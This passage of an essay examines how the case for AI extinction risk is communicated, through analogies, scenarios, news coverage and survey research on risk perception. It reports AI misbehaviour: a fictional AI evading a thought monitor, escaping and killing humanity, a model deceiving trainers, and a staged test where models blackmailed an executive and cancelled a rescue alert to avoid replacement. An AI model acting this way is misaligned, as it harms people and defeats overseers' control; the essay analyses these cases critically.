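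The paperclip maker can't settle that disagreement, because Bostrom stipulated that it cares about only one goal. The example shows that a very intelligent system could have a worthless goal. Thorstad disputes the claim that real systems will care about only one thing, arguing that most agents care about several and so have reasons to hold back.

### Midas, gorillas and a tiger cub

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains outer alignment with the story of King Midas in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He got his wish, but his food, drink and family turned to gold too. Developers could end up in the same position if they give a powerful machine a goal that leaves out something they care about.

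The Midas story is easier to take seriously than the paperclip story because Midas wanted something that people do want. But listeners may conclude that he only needed to phrase his wish better. Russell thinks people will never manage to write down everything they value, so developers should build machines that are unsure what people want and therefore have a reason to ask, or to let someone switch them off. The myth doesn't suggest that solution. It also doesn't illustrate inner alignment problems, because Midas got exactly what he asked for.

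Russell also uses gorillas to explain how greater intelligence can give one species power over another. Humans and gorillas share ancestors, but humans became more intelligent, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. Humans harmed them without setting out to, because they wanted farmland, timber and minerals and were better at getting what they wanted. Russell asks whether people could keep control of their own future if they shared the world with machines much more intelligent than themselves.

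AI developers design their systems, test them and choose which ones to keep. Gorillas never did any of this with humans, so the comparison gives no reason to think that developers will fail. The comparison also illustrates disempowerment better than extinction, because gorillas still exist but have no say in what happens to them.

Geoffrey Hinton has likened people developing AI to someone with a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be sure that it won't want to kill them when it grows up. Unlike the paperclip and gorilla examples, this comparison shows that an AI system's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how a stronger system will behave later. It also shows that the owner has to decide what to do while the cub is still small.

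Hinton's comparison to a tiger cub, though, makes the danger seem much more certain than his own estimate of 10–20%, because people know what tiger cubs grow into but nobody has seen a superintelligent AI. Listeners may also picture an AI that attacks by instinct, whereas the usual argument is about a system that removes people because they are in its way.

### The chess opponent

People hearing about the danger for the first time often ask exactly how a computer program could defeat eight billion people. Yudkowsky has long answered with an analogy to chess. A beginner playing a grandmaster can predict that the grandmaster will win, but not which moves the grandmaster will make, because anyone who could predict all of those moves would be just as good.

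*Deadly by Default*, a primer by a MIRI employee for "a smart high-schooler", argues that people will not be able to understand a superintelligence's plans, just as a chess beginner doesn't understand why a grandmaster moved a particular piece. Its other example is a dog with an upset stomach, which could never guess that the cure might involve a fungus from the Amazon, German steel and Japanese microscopes. The dog still benefits from the medicine, and the primer predicts that people will likewise follow an AI's advice without understanding it once their competitors are getting rich by doing so.

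These comparisons help rebut the idea that a danger is real only if someone can describe it in detail. They work less well as evidence that AI would win. Chess has fixed rules, both players start with equal forces, and skill decides nearly everything. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. A real conflict between people and an AI would fall somewhere between the two games. Chance, slow experiments and the need for factories would limit what intelligence could do, and humans would start with almost all the resources.

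The chess analogy also makes the argument hard to test. RAND's critics may be right that a superintelligence could use a method humans haven't thought of, but they could say this no matter how many methods RAND ruled out.

### A book with the conclusion in its title

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put many such comparisons into one long argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The blogger Scott Alexander (2025) describes the book's three parts in *Book Review*. In the first, they explain why they expect AI to be dangerous. The second is a story about an AI that kills everyone. In the third, they propose an international treaty to ban further progress in AI, enforced by inspections of large collections of computer chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on countries that break the ban.

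The first part concentrates on why an AI's goals would differ from the intended ones, mainly by comparing AI training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people evolved hunger, sexual desire, a longing for status and many other drives rather than a simple wish to pass on genes. In their ancestors' surroundings, these drives usually led to children. Today the same drives lead people to use contraception, join monasteries or try to become film stars. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to go wrong in a similar way. A developer would reward a system for following commands, and the system would acquire a mix of drives that make it obey during training but behave differently afterwards.

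They add that the results would be very hard to predict. Aliens who studied early humans might have worked out that humans would like fat, sugar and salt. The aliens would then have expected people to love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and would probably not have thought of ice cream.

To show how far a system could drift, the book imagines a chatbot called Mink, whose developers train it to keep users chatting. Alexander summarises four versions of what it might do after becoming superintelligent:

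- With no complications, Mink keeps people in cages and makes them express constant delight at its conversation.
- With a minor complication, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills all humans and talks to other AIs.
- With a modest complication, it finds strings of nonsense even more rewarding than conversation, and has its artificial partners send it those forever.
- With a big complication, it turns out to like angry partners better than happy ones.

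In the first version, the failure comes from wording, as in the factory story. The later versions come closer to Yudkowsky's original idea of a goal that nobody chose. In all four, Mink tells its developers during training that it wants to have good conversations with people, because that keeps them happy.

Alexander thinks the book makes this part of the case remarkably well, but asks whether it is the part that most people doubt. Field's survey suggests that AI experts' doubts are spread across several steps of the argument.

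### Is AI training like evolution?

Critics of the comparison with evolution say there are better ones, and *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes dog breeding. Breeders selected dogs for good behaviour in human-built surroundings, and dogs acquired habits that suit those surroundings. AI developers likewise choose what a system learns from and which behaviour to reward, so on this view they are closer to breeders than to natural selection. People who start from dog breeding will be much less worried about AI than people who start from evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans who become monks or use contraception.

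*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to relying on any broad comparison. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, but nobody would use that fact to estimate casualties in Ukraine when there are reports from the war itself. Loose comparisons may have been the best evidence about AI in 2005, but researchers can now study how trained systems behave.

This is a strong objection, but its direct evidence comes from systems that people can still correct. That evidence is a weaker guide to how a system would behave once it could ignore people, which is where the disagreement matters most. Comparisons with dogs and early humans can't supply the missing evidence.

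Yudkowsky and Soares recommend using biological comparisons with care. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that the genetic instructions for a human being had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. A complete guide to faking friendship would not have fitted, so the easiest way for natural selection to make people seem like good friends was to make them actually care about their friends. AI training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers directly, so an AI could hold an enormous collection of friendly-sounding responses with no friendliness behind them.

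They present this difference as a further reason for concern, but it also weakens the original comparison. If AI training differs so much from natural selection, the human case shows only that such a process can miss its target, not how often AI training will miss or by how much.

### Won't an AI trained on human writing be human?

A more specific objection is that language models, unlike evolution, learn from human writing. That writing includes many descriptions of kindness, promises and regret, so models may absorb human values from it.

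Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) answer the question in their title, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, by describing an actress who studies all the drunks in a bar until she can predict what each of them will say. Doing this doesn't make her drunk, and being drunk would make her worse at it, since she might confuse one customer with another. Predicting many people takes different mental machinery from being one of them. They conclude that a model could produce noble sentiments, and move its users to tears, without having such sentiments itself.

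The actress analogy shows that imitating people doesn't prove a model is like them inside. But the actress stays sober because alcohol would make her predictions worse, whereas caring about people wouldn't obviously make a model worse at predicting what they write. She also had a personality before she walked into the bar, and a model has none before training. By comparing a model to an actress, Yudkowsky and Soares encourage readers to imagine a hidden self behind the performance, although they say that what is there is unknown.

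Their written conclusion is more modest than the image. They say that nobody should expect humanlike motives to appear by themselves, and that people who think developers can create them deliberately need further arguments. That is reasonable, but someone who expects a model to have alien motives needs further arguments too.

*Deadly by Default* explains the same gap between behaviour and motives by comparing AI training to raising children. Parents and schools set rules hoping to teach empathy, but some children only learn to avoid punishment. It immediately warns that taking the comparison too far could mislead readers into thinking that AI systems must be self-aware. Few of the other comparisons come with such a warning.

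### Stories about how it would happen

Unlike a comparison, a story can show how one step leads to the next. In the second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a company called DeepAI builds a system named Sable and runs it on all its chips at once, using a new technique that makes it much more intelligent. A smaller AI watches for forbidden thoughts, but Sable develops a way of thinking that the smaller AI doesn't recognise. Sable then arranges for the version DeepAI sells to the public to inherit its wish to escape. Copies of that version find each other online, steal Sable's software and pay for computers with stolen cryptocurrency.

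Sable then releases a virus that causes what seems like a mild cold, and cancer a month later. Desperate for cures, people give Sable more and more computing power and put AI to work throughout the economy. Once Sable no longer needs people to keep the electricity on, it kills them or lets them die as a side effect of its industry, for example because waste heat has boiled the oceans.

Each detail added to a story about AI destroying humanity makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen. If the story needs eight things to go a certain way, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 17% chance of happening, and a ninth detail can only lower it. Yet a detailed story often feels more likely than a vague one. YouGov's respondents, for example, were more concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race than about it ending for any reason.

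The opposite mistake is to find a weak point in the story and dismiss the danger. Suppose there are 30 different ways for AI to kill everyone, only one of which can happen, and each has a 0.5% chance. A reader would be right to call any one of them far-fetched, but the total risk would be 15%. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that Sable is only an example. Someone who accepts the chess comparison should expect real events to differ from the story, since people would not be able to predict the AI's moves.

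Alexander complains that the book's example is unnecessarily dramatic. He writes that every twist gives readers another chance to decide that the story "sounds kind of crazy". He particularly dislikes the new technique because it makes one AI suddenly dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a jump, but most of their colleagues do not. Alexander argues that the two should defend that expectation openly instead of building it into the plot.

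Alexander prefers *AI 2027*, a scenario published online in April 2025, which he helped to write. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Alexander summarizes it as a "boring story" about an AI that gradually becomes misaligned while its developers are testing it. They release it for the usual commercial reasons, and people gradually give it control of the economy because that makes financial sense. The scenario has two endings, one in which the AI wipes out humanity and one in which its developers slow down and keep control, so readers can see a decision that would change the outcome.

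Readers have to accept fewer surprises in a boring story, but a year in the title is itself a very specific detail. If the same events took until 2035, the forecast would be wrong without weakening the argument about losing control, though many readers would probably not separate the two.

News explainers have much less space. In September 2026, Axios explained how AI could kill everyone by listing possibilities. A rogue AI could copy itself, resist being shut down, cripple infrastructure with a cyberattack, develop biological or chemical weapons, or help build a more powerful successor before humans understood it. A list avoids the false precision of a story, and is harder to refute by disproving one item. But it doesn't show readers how one event leads to the next, or why an AI would do any of it.

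The Axios list also mixes up the two main routes to catastrophe, which are AI going rogue and people misusing it. It describes a rogue AI developing weapons "for nefarious actors", but a rogue system would have no obvious need for such people, and they could do harm with an AI that isn't rogue. A reader could easily conclude that preventing one danger would prevent both.

### What gets lost on the way from the laboratory

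Experiments seem to give researchers real events to describe instead of invented stories. Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, told readers of National Geographic that advanced models in experiments had resorted to blackmail, spying on companies "and even murder" to stop people from switching them off. Yoshua Bengio told her that in many experiments AI seems to have "a sense of self-preservation".

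In the best-known of these experiments, which Anthropic published in 2025, researchers gave models from several developers control of the email at a company whose employees were all fictional. Each model learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a dangerously hot server room, and some models cancelled the alert that would have brought help. The researchers had designed these situations to leave the model few other ways of avoiding replacement.

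The word "murder" conveys none of this, nor does it convey how often the models did these things or whether they would do them outside a test. Stone does say that the experiments don't prove AI will one day try to wipe out humanity. But people who repeat the claim may leave out that caveat, and even the Center for AI Safety lists "AIs blackmailing humans" among real incidents, next to a fraud that cost actual companies money.

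An accurate version can fit in one sentence, such as "In a staged test, many AI models blackmailed a fictional manager who was going to replace them." It is less frightening, but it still conveys the point of the experiment, which is that a model can choose a harmful act to avoid being replaced even though its developers trained it to be harmless.

The phrase "self-preservation" causes a different problem, because it explains the behaviour as well as describing it. Melanie Mitchell, who studies human and machine intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, offers another explanation, which is that the models were trained on many stories about rogue AI and may be playing a role. She then asks what difference that would make to the people affected. It would make none to a victim, but it could matter a great deal to developers. Removing such stories from the training material might stop a model that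 was playing a role, but would do little about one that had worked out that it couldn't reach its goal if it were switched off.

### The AI Doc and online video

In 2026 the argument reached cinemas in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) describes how he first talks to people who expect disaster and becomes convinced that humanity is heading for misery, if not extinction. His wife asks him to find some hope, so he interviews enthusiasts, then others who might help him make sense of it all.

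The expected baby makes the stakes clear without any technical explanation. However, the film's first interviews are with pessimists and enthusiasts, who disagree about the consequences of enormously powerful AI but agree that it is coming, so viewers hear little in this part about whether it is. Emily Bender, a linguist who doubts it, gave the filmmakers an interview and was unhappy with the result. She and Decca Muldowney call the film a vehicle for hype "of the doomer-booster variety".

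Few people saw the film in a cinema. According to The Numbers' *The AI Doc*, it opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March and took $646,020 in its first weekend, or about $820 per cinema. It made about $1.27 million altogether, which at $12 a ticket would be little more than 100,000 viewers. Documentaries can still draw crowds. In October, Fuster (2026) reported in *'You Can See Everything' Earns Largest Doc Opening in 13 Years* that another documentary had taken $15 million in its opening weekend, 23 times as much as *The AI Doc* took in its own.

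The film has since moved to the streaming service Peacock, so its total audience is larger than the ticket sales suggest. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit whose co-founders appear in the film, has a page for *The AI Doc* that offers a discussion guide for viewers asking "what now?" and invites them to join a campaign.

Online videos are free to watch and can cover a new subject within days. Miles's stamp collector video is one of the older examples. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, made a video about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, titled *The AI book that's freaking out national security advisors*. The title attracts attention by mentioning frightened advisors but gives no reason to share their fear. The video links to 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, which offers reading recommendations, a newsletter and job advertisements, so the video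 is partly a way to recruit people into the field.

View counts are not directly comparable with cinema ticket sales, because someone who buys a ticket will probably watch all 104 minutes, while an online viewer may leave long before the argument ends. This matters especially for an argument with several steps, because a viewer who leaves after the first step has heard only that AI is becoming very capable.

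### The Center for AI Safety's advice

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement of 2023, has also published *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide to talking about the subject with friends or strangers. It reduces the message to two points: many experts believe that people will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans, and there is a good chance that nobody will be able to control them. The Center recommends using everyday words and starting from shared values, such as wanting technology to work as intended. It also advises readers to mention real incidents, explain how they became interested, listen to the other person's worries and offer some hope.

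The Center's two-point message is easy to remember, but it doesn't explain why an AI wouldn't simply do what people tell it to. Listeners may well ask about this, and the paperclip, evolution and actress comparisons are meant to address it. Someone who follows the Center's advice will probably need one of those comparisons within a minute or two.

Plain words can also change the meaning. The Center suggests replacing "existential risk" with "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes", but "human extinction" leaves out disempowerment. It also suggests replacing "alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control", which is a different idea because an AI could be under human control without sharing human goals.

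The advice to stay grounded works better for some steps of the argument than for others. The Center mentions frauds that used faked video and a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide, and calls it "a small step" from there to future systems with higher stakes. These cases are good evidence that people misuse AI and that developers can't fully control its behavior, but they don't show that an AI could overpower humanity, the step many listeners find hardest to believe.

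Yudkowsky and Soares follow the advice on jargon but ignore most of the advice on tone. Their title contains no technical terms and no reassurance. Alexander attributes the difference to what the two camps believe. He guesses that MIRI puts the risk at around 95–99%, so it sees small improvements in company policy as hopelessly inadequate, while people with lower estimates would rather keep on good terms with companies and governments. Each side says what it thinks is true and also believes its approach is better publicity.

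The Center offers hope because it expects people without hope to give up. It points to government testing of AI models, international cooperation and the option of writing to elected representatives. The Center for AI Safety's *How to Talk About AI Safety*, a shorter version of the advice, recommends "reassurance paired with concrete action". Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest actions, including protesting and voting, but they present them as the way to get a worldwide ban, without which they expect everyone to die. Reassurance can also go out of date. For example, the longer version cites tests run by the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed in 2025, removing the word "safety".

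*Talking to friends and the public*, from the campaign group ControlAI, relies more on authority. It supplies quotations from Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies for supporters to use in conversation. Quotations are quick to use and show that the worry isn't confined to cranks. But they don't explain the argument, and a sceptic can answer with a quotation from Yann LeCun. The Center's suggestion that speakers admit their own uncertainty is more likely to hold up against that reply.

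The Center makes the demand for safety sound like common sense by saying that nobody would drive a car without brakes or fly in an untested plane. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has used cars to make the opposite point, that the situation is very strange. He imagines Ford announcing that its cars might decide to run over crowds of people as they become more capable, and that this is "a long-term research challenge" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Clark's version is closer to the actual problem because brakes that work on a test track will work the same way on the road, whereas an AI model may detect that it is being tested, so a good result may not show how it will behave afterwards.

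## Why is a chance of extinction hard to take in?

Someone who understands the argument still has to decide how seriously to take a 5% or 10% chance that everyone will die. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that 185 Americans surveyed in July 2022 gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction within 100 years. But they also said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. Psychologists have studied several reasons why people might not take in such a risk, mostly using climate reports, charity appeals and health campaigns, so it is uncertain how much of this research applies to warnings about AI.

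### What people hear in "unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Unlikely" means a chance below 33%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understood the words that way. The researchers showed 13 sentences from an IPCC report to 223 people from the University of Illinois community, who used a slider to mark the probability they thought each sentence was meant to convey. Some participants saw only the sentences, some could also look up the official meanings in a table, and others saw a range of numbers next to each probability phrase.

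When the sentence contained no numbers, readers' median interpretation of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely" and more than three times the official limit. The median for "very likely", which officially means more than 90%, was 86%, and a quarter of readers put it below 70%. Adding the numbers to the sentence lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%, still above the official limit.

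Awkward sentences may have caused some of this. To get enough examples of each phrase, the researchers reversed a few statements, so that participants read it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. Anyone who missed the "not" would have answered near the wrong end of the scale. But readers also pulled "very likely" towards the middle, though it didn't have this problem. Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Budescu (2016) notes in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that people in all 25 samples read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

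If people interpret statements about AI the same way, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and calls it "very unlikely" could lead listeners to think it is one in three. A researcher who is almost certain of disaster and calls it "very likely" would sound less sure than they are. The public would then underestimate how much the two disagree.

Numbers help readers most when they appear in the sentence itself. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people, most of them Australian, sentences from American intelligence reports. When the sentences included ranges in brackets, such as "very unlikely (5–20%)", readers' interpretations overlapped with the official guidelines by 66% on average, compared with 32% for words alone. A link to a table of meanings helped much less. In Budescu's international study, participants clicked such a link only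 one time in eight.

Even professionals differ over what these words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found that 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. One possible reason is that a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is very high for someone about to ski down the slope. People may also call extinction "likely" when they mean "likely enough to worry about". If so, some of the 27% of voters who told The Argument that AI was likely to cause extinction may have been thinking of a probability well below 50%. However, none of these experiments used statements about AI.

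### Ten per cent of what?

A number removes the ambiguity of the word but can still be hard to picture. A 10% chance of rain means that it rains on about ten out of a hundred days like this one. We can't count extinctions that way because we have only one Earth. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, had no large set of trials to rely on either. An expert's judgement may be good enough to act on without such trials, but listeners still have no cases to count.

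People's estimates of the risk from AI can also fall sharply once they see the odds of rare events. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described one such experiment in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Several hundred members of the public first gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After seeing eight or ten examples of low-probability events, the same people gave a median of one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

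In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, and several participants chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name" rather than a particular probability. Karger isn't sure how to interpret their answers. This is direct evidence about how people judge AI risk, and it suggests that many people have no stable estimate for a communicator to correct.

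Examples can also improve a guess. During the interview, Rodriguez first put an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting at less than one in a million. After Karger told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of around one in 50,000. But nobody can look up the true chance of extinction, so we can't check whether seeing examples brings people's guesses closer to it.

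Restating a risk can make it easier to grasp, but each version leaves something out. Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, slightly less than the estimate from a safety researcher that made news in September 2026. If the risk is the same every year, it must be about 1.05% a year for the ten yearly chances of survival to multiply to 90%. About 3 million of the 340 million people in the United States, or just under 1%, die each year from all causes. The risk from AI would roughly double an average American's chance of dying in a given year.

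| How to state the risk | What this version hides |
|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | When the danger is greatest, and whether it ends after ten years |
| About 1% a year | How the risk adds up, to about 41% over 50 years if it stays constant |
| Ten out of a hundred possible futures | That nobody has counted any futures, and the figure is a personal judgement |
| About the same as an average American's yearly risk of death | That ordinary deaths leave survivors, while extinction would kill everyone |
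| About 800 million deaths on average | That 800 million is not the expected toll of any actual event, since either everyone dies or nobody does |

The yearly figure is probably the most misleading of these if people hear it alone. It sounds small, and it is based on a constant risk, while people who fear AI usually expect the danger to grow as systems become more capable. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends giving the same risk in more than one format, such as a percentage and a number of people out of 100. It also warns against comparing odds such as "1 in 500" and "1 in 700", because some readers think the larger number means a larger risk.

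### Eight billion deaths

The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that people help others because of how they feel, and that one person is easier to picture and feel for than many. In the charity experiments reported in *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) found that compassion may start to decline as soon as a second life is in danger, but that describing several people as a single unit could reverse the decline. If one child can move a donor more than two can, a speaker can't assume that eight billion deaths will feel a thousand times worse than eight million.

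The effect is not reliable, though. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports finding no difference between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many. *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* cites an analysis in which fear and anger were more common in news stories and social media posts that mentioned fewer deaths. But texts about one or two deaths are often about crimes, which give writers someone to be angry with, so the number of deaths may not be the cause. This research is also about other people's suffering. Extinction would include the listener and everyone they love, which could make it feel very different.

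To test people's sensitivity to scale, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction from any of several causes, including AI, would have to be this century before preventing it became the highest priority of governments and society. Half of the participants had first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The median answer for extinction was 9.5% among people who had been asked about the city first and 20% among those who hadn't. People seem not to have fully considered the size of the disaster until they had a smaller one to compare it with.

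Even then, they were no more willing to put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare, education or homelessness when dividing limited resources. In another experiment, the researchers spent 10–15 minutes teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, but this didn't make preventing extinction a higher priority for them either. Unexpectedly, it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, perhaps because the lesson made them think harder about probability.

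As in the polls about AI, the answers depended on whether people had to choose between issues. When asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". When a different group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. But the rankings for extinction were more spread out than random rankings would have been, so many people must have placed it near the top and many others near the bottom.

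People may also disagree about what makes extinction bad. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) describes an experiment using three outcomes adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranks them in that order, from best to worst, but people can differ over which step is worse, the one from no deaths to 80% or the one from 80% to 100%. Someone who counts deaths will choose the first step, because it kills four times as many people. Someone who thinks mainly of humanity's future will choose the second, because only extinction makes recovery impossible.

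Parfit thought the second step was worse but expected most people to disagree. The researchers put different versions of the question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. The table covers only those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. It shows how many of them thought the second step was worse, meaning that they saw extinction as uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
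|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, goes on to a long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterilisation versions suggest that sympathy for the victims draws attention away from the lost future, although the American result for sterilisation could be due to chance. The reminder's effect suggests that many people hadn't thought about that future but considered it important once someone mentioned it. Some may instead have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since the reminder directed their attention to it. Most Americans who read the reminder still thought the first 80% of deaths made the bigger difference.

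Among 28 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, 86% saw extinction as uniquely bad without any prompting. A specialist who warns of extinction may therefore be thinking of everything humanity could have become, while most listeners are thinking of an enormous number of deaths. Neither view is a mistake in reasoning. Someone can understand the argument about future generations and still care more about people alive now.

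People who see extinction as only somewhat worse than a smaller catastrophe will probably still want to prevent it. In Schubert and colleagues' first study, 78% of 183 Americans called extinction bad, and on average they felt strongly that humanity needed to prevent it. How much worse people think extinction is matters more when a government has to choose between risks. A person who counts only deaths would think extinction a quarter worse than a catastrophe that killed 80% of people, and would prioritize preventing the smaller catastrophe if it were, say, twice as likely. The experiment didn't mention AI or disempowerment.

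### HAL and the Terminator

Coleman and colleagues asked Americans what they had pictured while answering questions about extinction. Most had assumed a catastrophe that killed everyone and involved great suffering. When people picture an AI catastrophe, many of the details come from films. Stone traces the popular image of a rebellious machine to HAL, the computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which stops cooperating with the astronauts on its spacecraft and turns off their life support. The Terminator, a killer robot that looks human, is an even more familiar example.

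The researchers argue that an AI could threaten humanity without a robot body, because a system connected to the internet could act through computers, money and people. It could also do so without malice, as the paperclip story shows. Yoshua Bengio told Stone that it wouldn't need to be conscious either, although films tend to suggest that a machine must become conscious before it turns on its makers. An AI system trained in virology could help a terrorist create a pandemic without being aware of anything.

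HAL is a better illustration than the Terminator. It has no body to chase people with, and it starts killing the crew after it discovers that they plan to disconnect it. That is close to the argument that a system might resist being switched off because being off would stop it from finishing its task. But HAL also speaks in a calm human voice and seems afraid when an astronaut shuts it down, so viewers may remember a character with feelings and miss the reasoning behind its actions.

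The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the researchers have an imagination problem too. He told Stone that people who expect AI to turn on humanity are attributing to it the values of Silicon Valley founders, who pursue growth whatever the harm. This might explain why the idea appeals to some people in the technology industry, but it doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which applies as much to an AI built to make paperclips as to one with a founder's values.

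Stone's claim that HAL "planted an idea in the public's imagination" is plausible cultural history, but it isn't a measurement of the film's effect on beliefs. A vivid scene might make a danger seem more likely, as a detailed story can, or it might lead people to dismiss a warning about AI as science fiction because it reminds them of the Terminator. Polls can't separate these effects, and YouGov's answer option "Robots / artificial intelligence" may itself have brought killer robots to mind. To separate them, researchers could randomly assign people to see such images or not before reading the same warning, then compare how likely the two groups thought the danger was and how they expected it to happen.

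### Fear without anything to do

Some speakers try to overcome all of these obstacles by frightening people. Researchers in health communication call a message that does this a *fear appeal*. The best-known theory of how fear appeals work is the *extended parallel process model*, developed by the communication researcher Kim Witte. It predicts that the result depends on *efficacy*, the belief that something can be done about a threat and that one can do it. The model has four steps:

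1. *Judging the threat.* Listeners ask how serious it is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message and never consider what to do about it, as *A Tailored Motivational Messages Library* explains.
2. *Judging the response.* If the threat seems serious enough, listeners ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they are able to take it.
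3. *Controlling the danger.* If both answers are yes, they act to protect themselves.
4. *Controlling the fear.* If either answer is no, they try to get rid of the fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoiding the subject, rejecting the message and playing down the danger as typical reactions. Drivers who see a warning about texting might convince themselves that they can text safely, according to *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving*.

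The strongest evidence supports telling people how to cope with a threat. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, in support of including this information. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* cites another, which found that health messages based on the model had positive effects on behaviour.

Researchers disagree more about whether fear itself helps. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road safety experiments, describes contradictory findings and questions the assumption that fear directly makes people act. It discusses an alternative theory, that emotions mostly work as feedback. A driver who has a frightening moment while overtaking on a bend may learn not to do it again, but a frightening film about someone else's crash may not teach the same lesson.

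Evidence that coping information helps also does not prove the model's fourth step, that fear without efficacy backfires. Suppose a frightening message alone persuades 5% of people to act, and the same message with clear advice persuades 15%. The advice would be very valuable, but the message would still have done some good without it. To show that it backfires, researchers would have to find that people who received only the frightening message did less than people who received no message.

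The model predicts that a speaker who says AI may kill everyone, but suggests no action, will fail in two ways. Listeners who find the claim far-fetched will stop at the first step. Those who believe it will be frightened and have no response to consider, so they may change the subject or decide that people have always predicted the end of the world. Both groups may seem unconcerned, but the first needs better reasons to believe in the danger, while more frightening details would only give the second more fear to get rid of.

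The health and driving research did not test this prediction on AI, and some ways of testing it would miss the effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, for example, surveyed people who had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. People who deal with the fear by avoiding the subject would probably not have attended.

AI also differs from the dangers the model usually deals with, which people can quickly reduce for themselves, for example by getting a vaccine or putting away their phone. Nobody can protect their own family from human extinction, and one letter to a politician barely changes the risk. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 92% of Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. But respondents rated how much ordinary citizens could do at only 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.8 for governments, 4.9 for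 companies and 4.0 for social movements.

Many people therefore seem to believe that a solution is possible but out of their hands. The Center for AI Safety's advice to pair reassurance with concrete action fits the model only if listeners believe the action would make a difference. A speaker who exaggerates what one letter can achieve would mislead them. It would be more accurate to say that governments could reduce the danger and that a letter is a small part of getting them to act, but this may not give listeners enough sense of efficacy to have the effect that clear advice has in health campaigns.

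## Why do many people doubt the researchers who warn them?

Most people can't check a claim about what future AI systems will do, so they have to judge the people who make it. Many of the best-known warnings come from employees of the companies that build AI. They see new systems before the public does, but their jobs also give listeners a reason to question their motives. Both their early access and the doubts about their motives mattered in September 2026, when one researcher's resignation drew far more attention than earlier warnings from inside the industry.

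### Three posts from Anthropic

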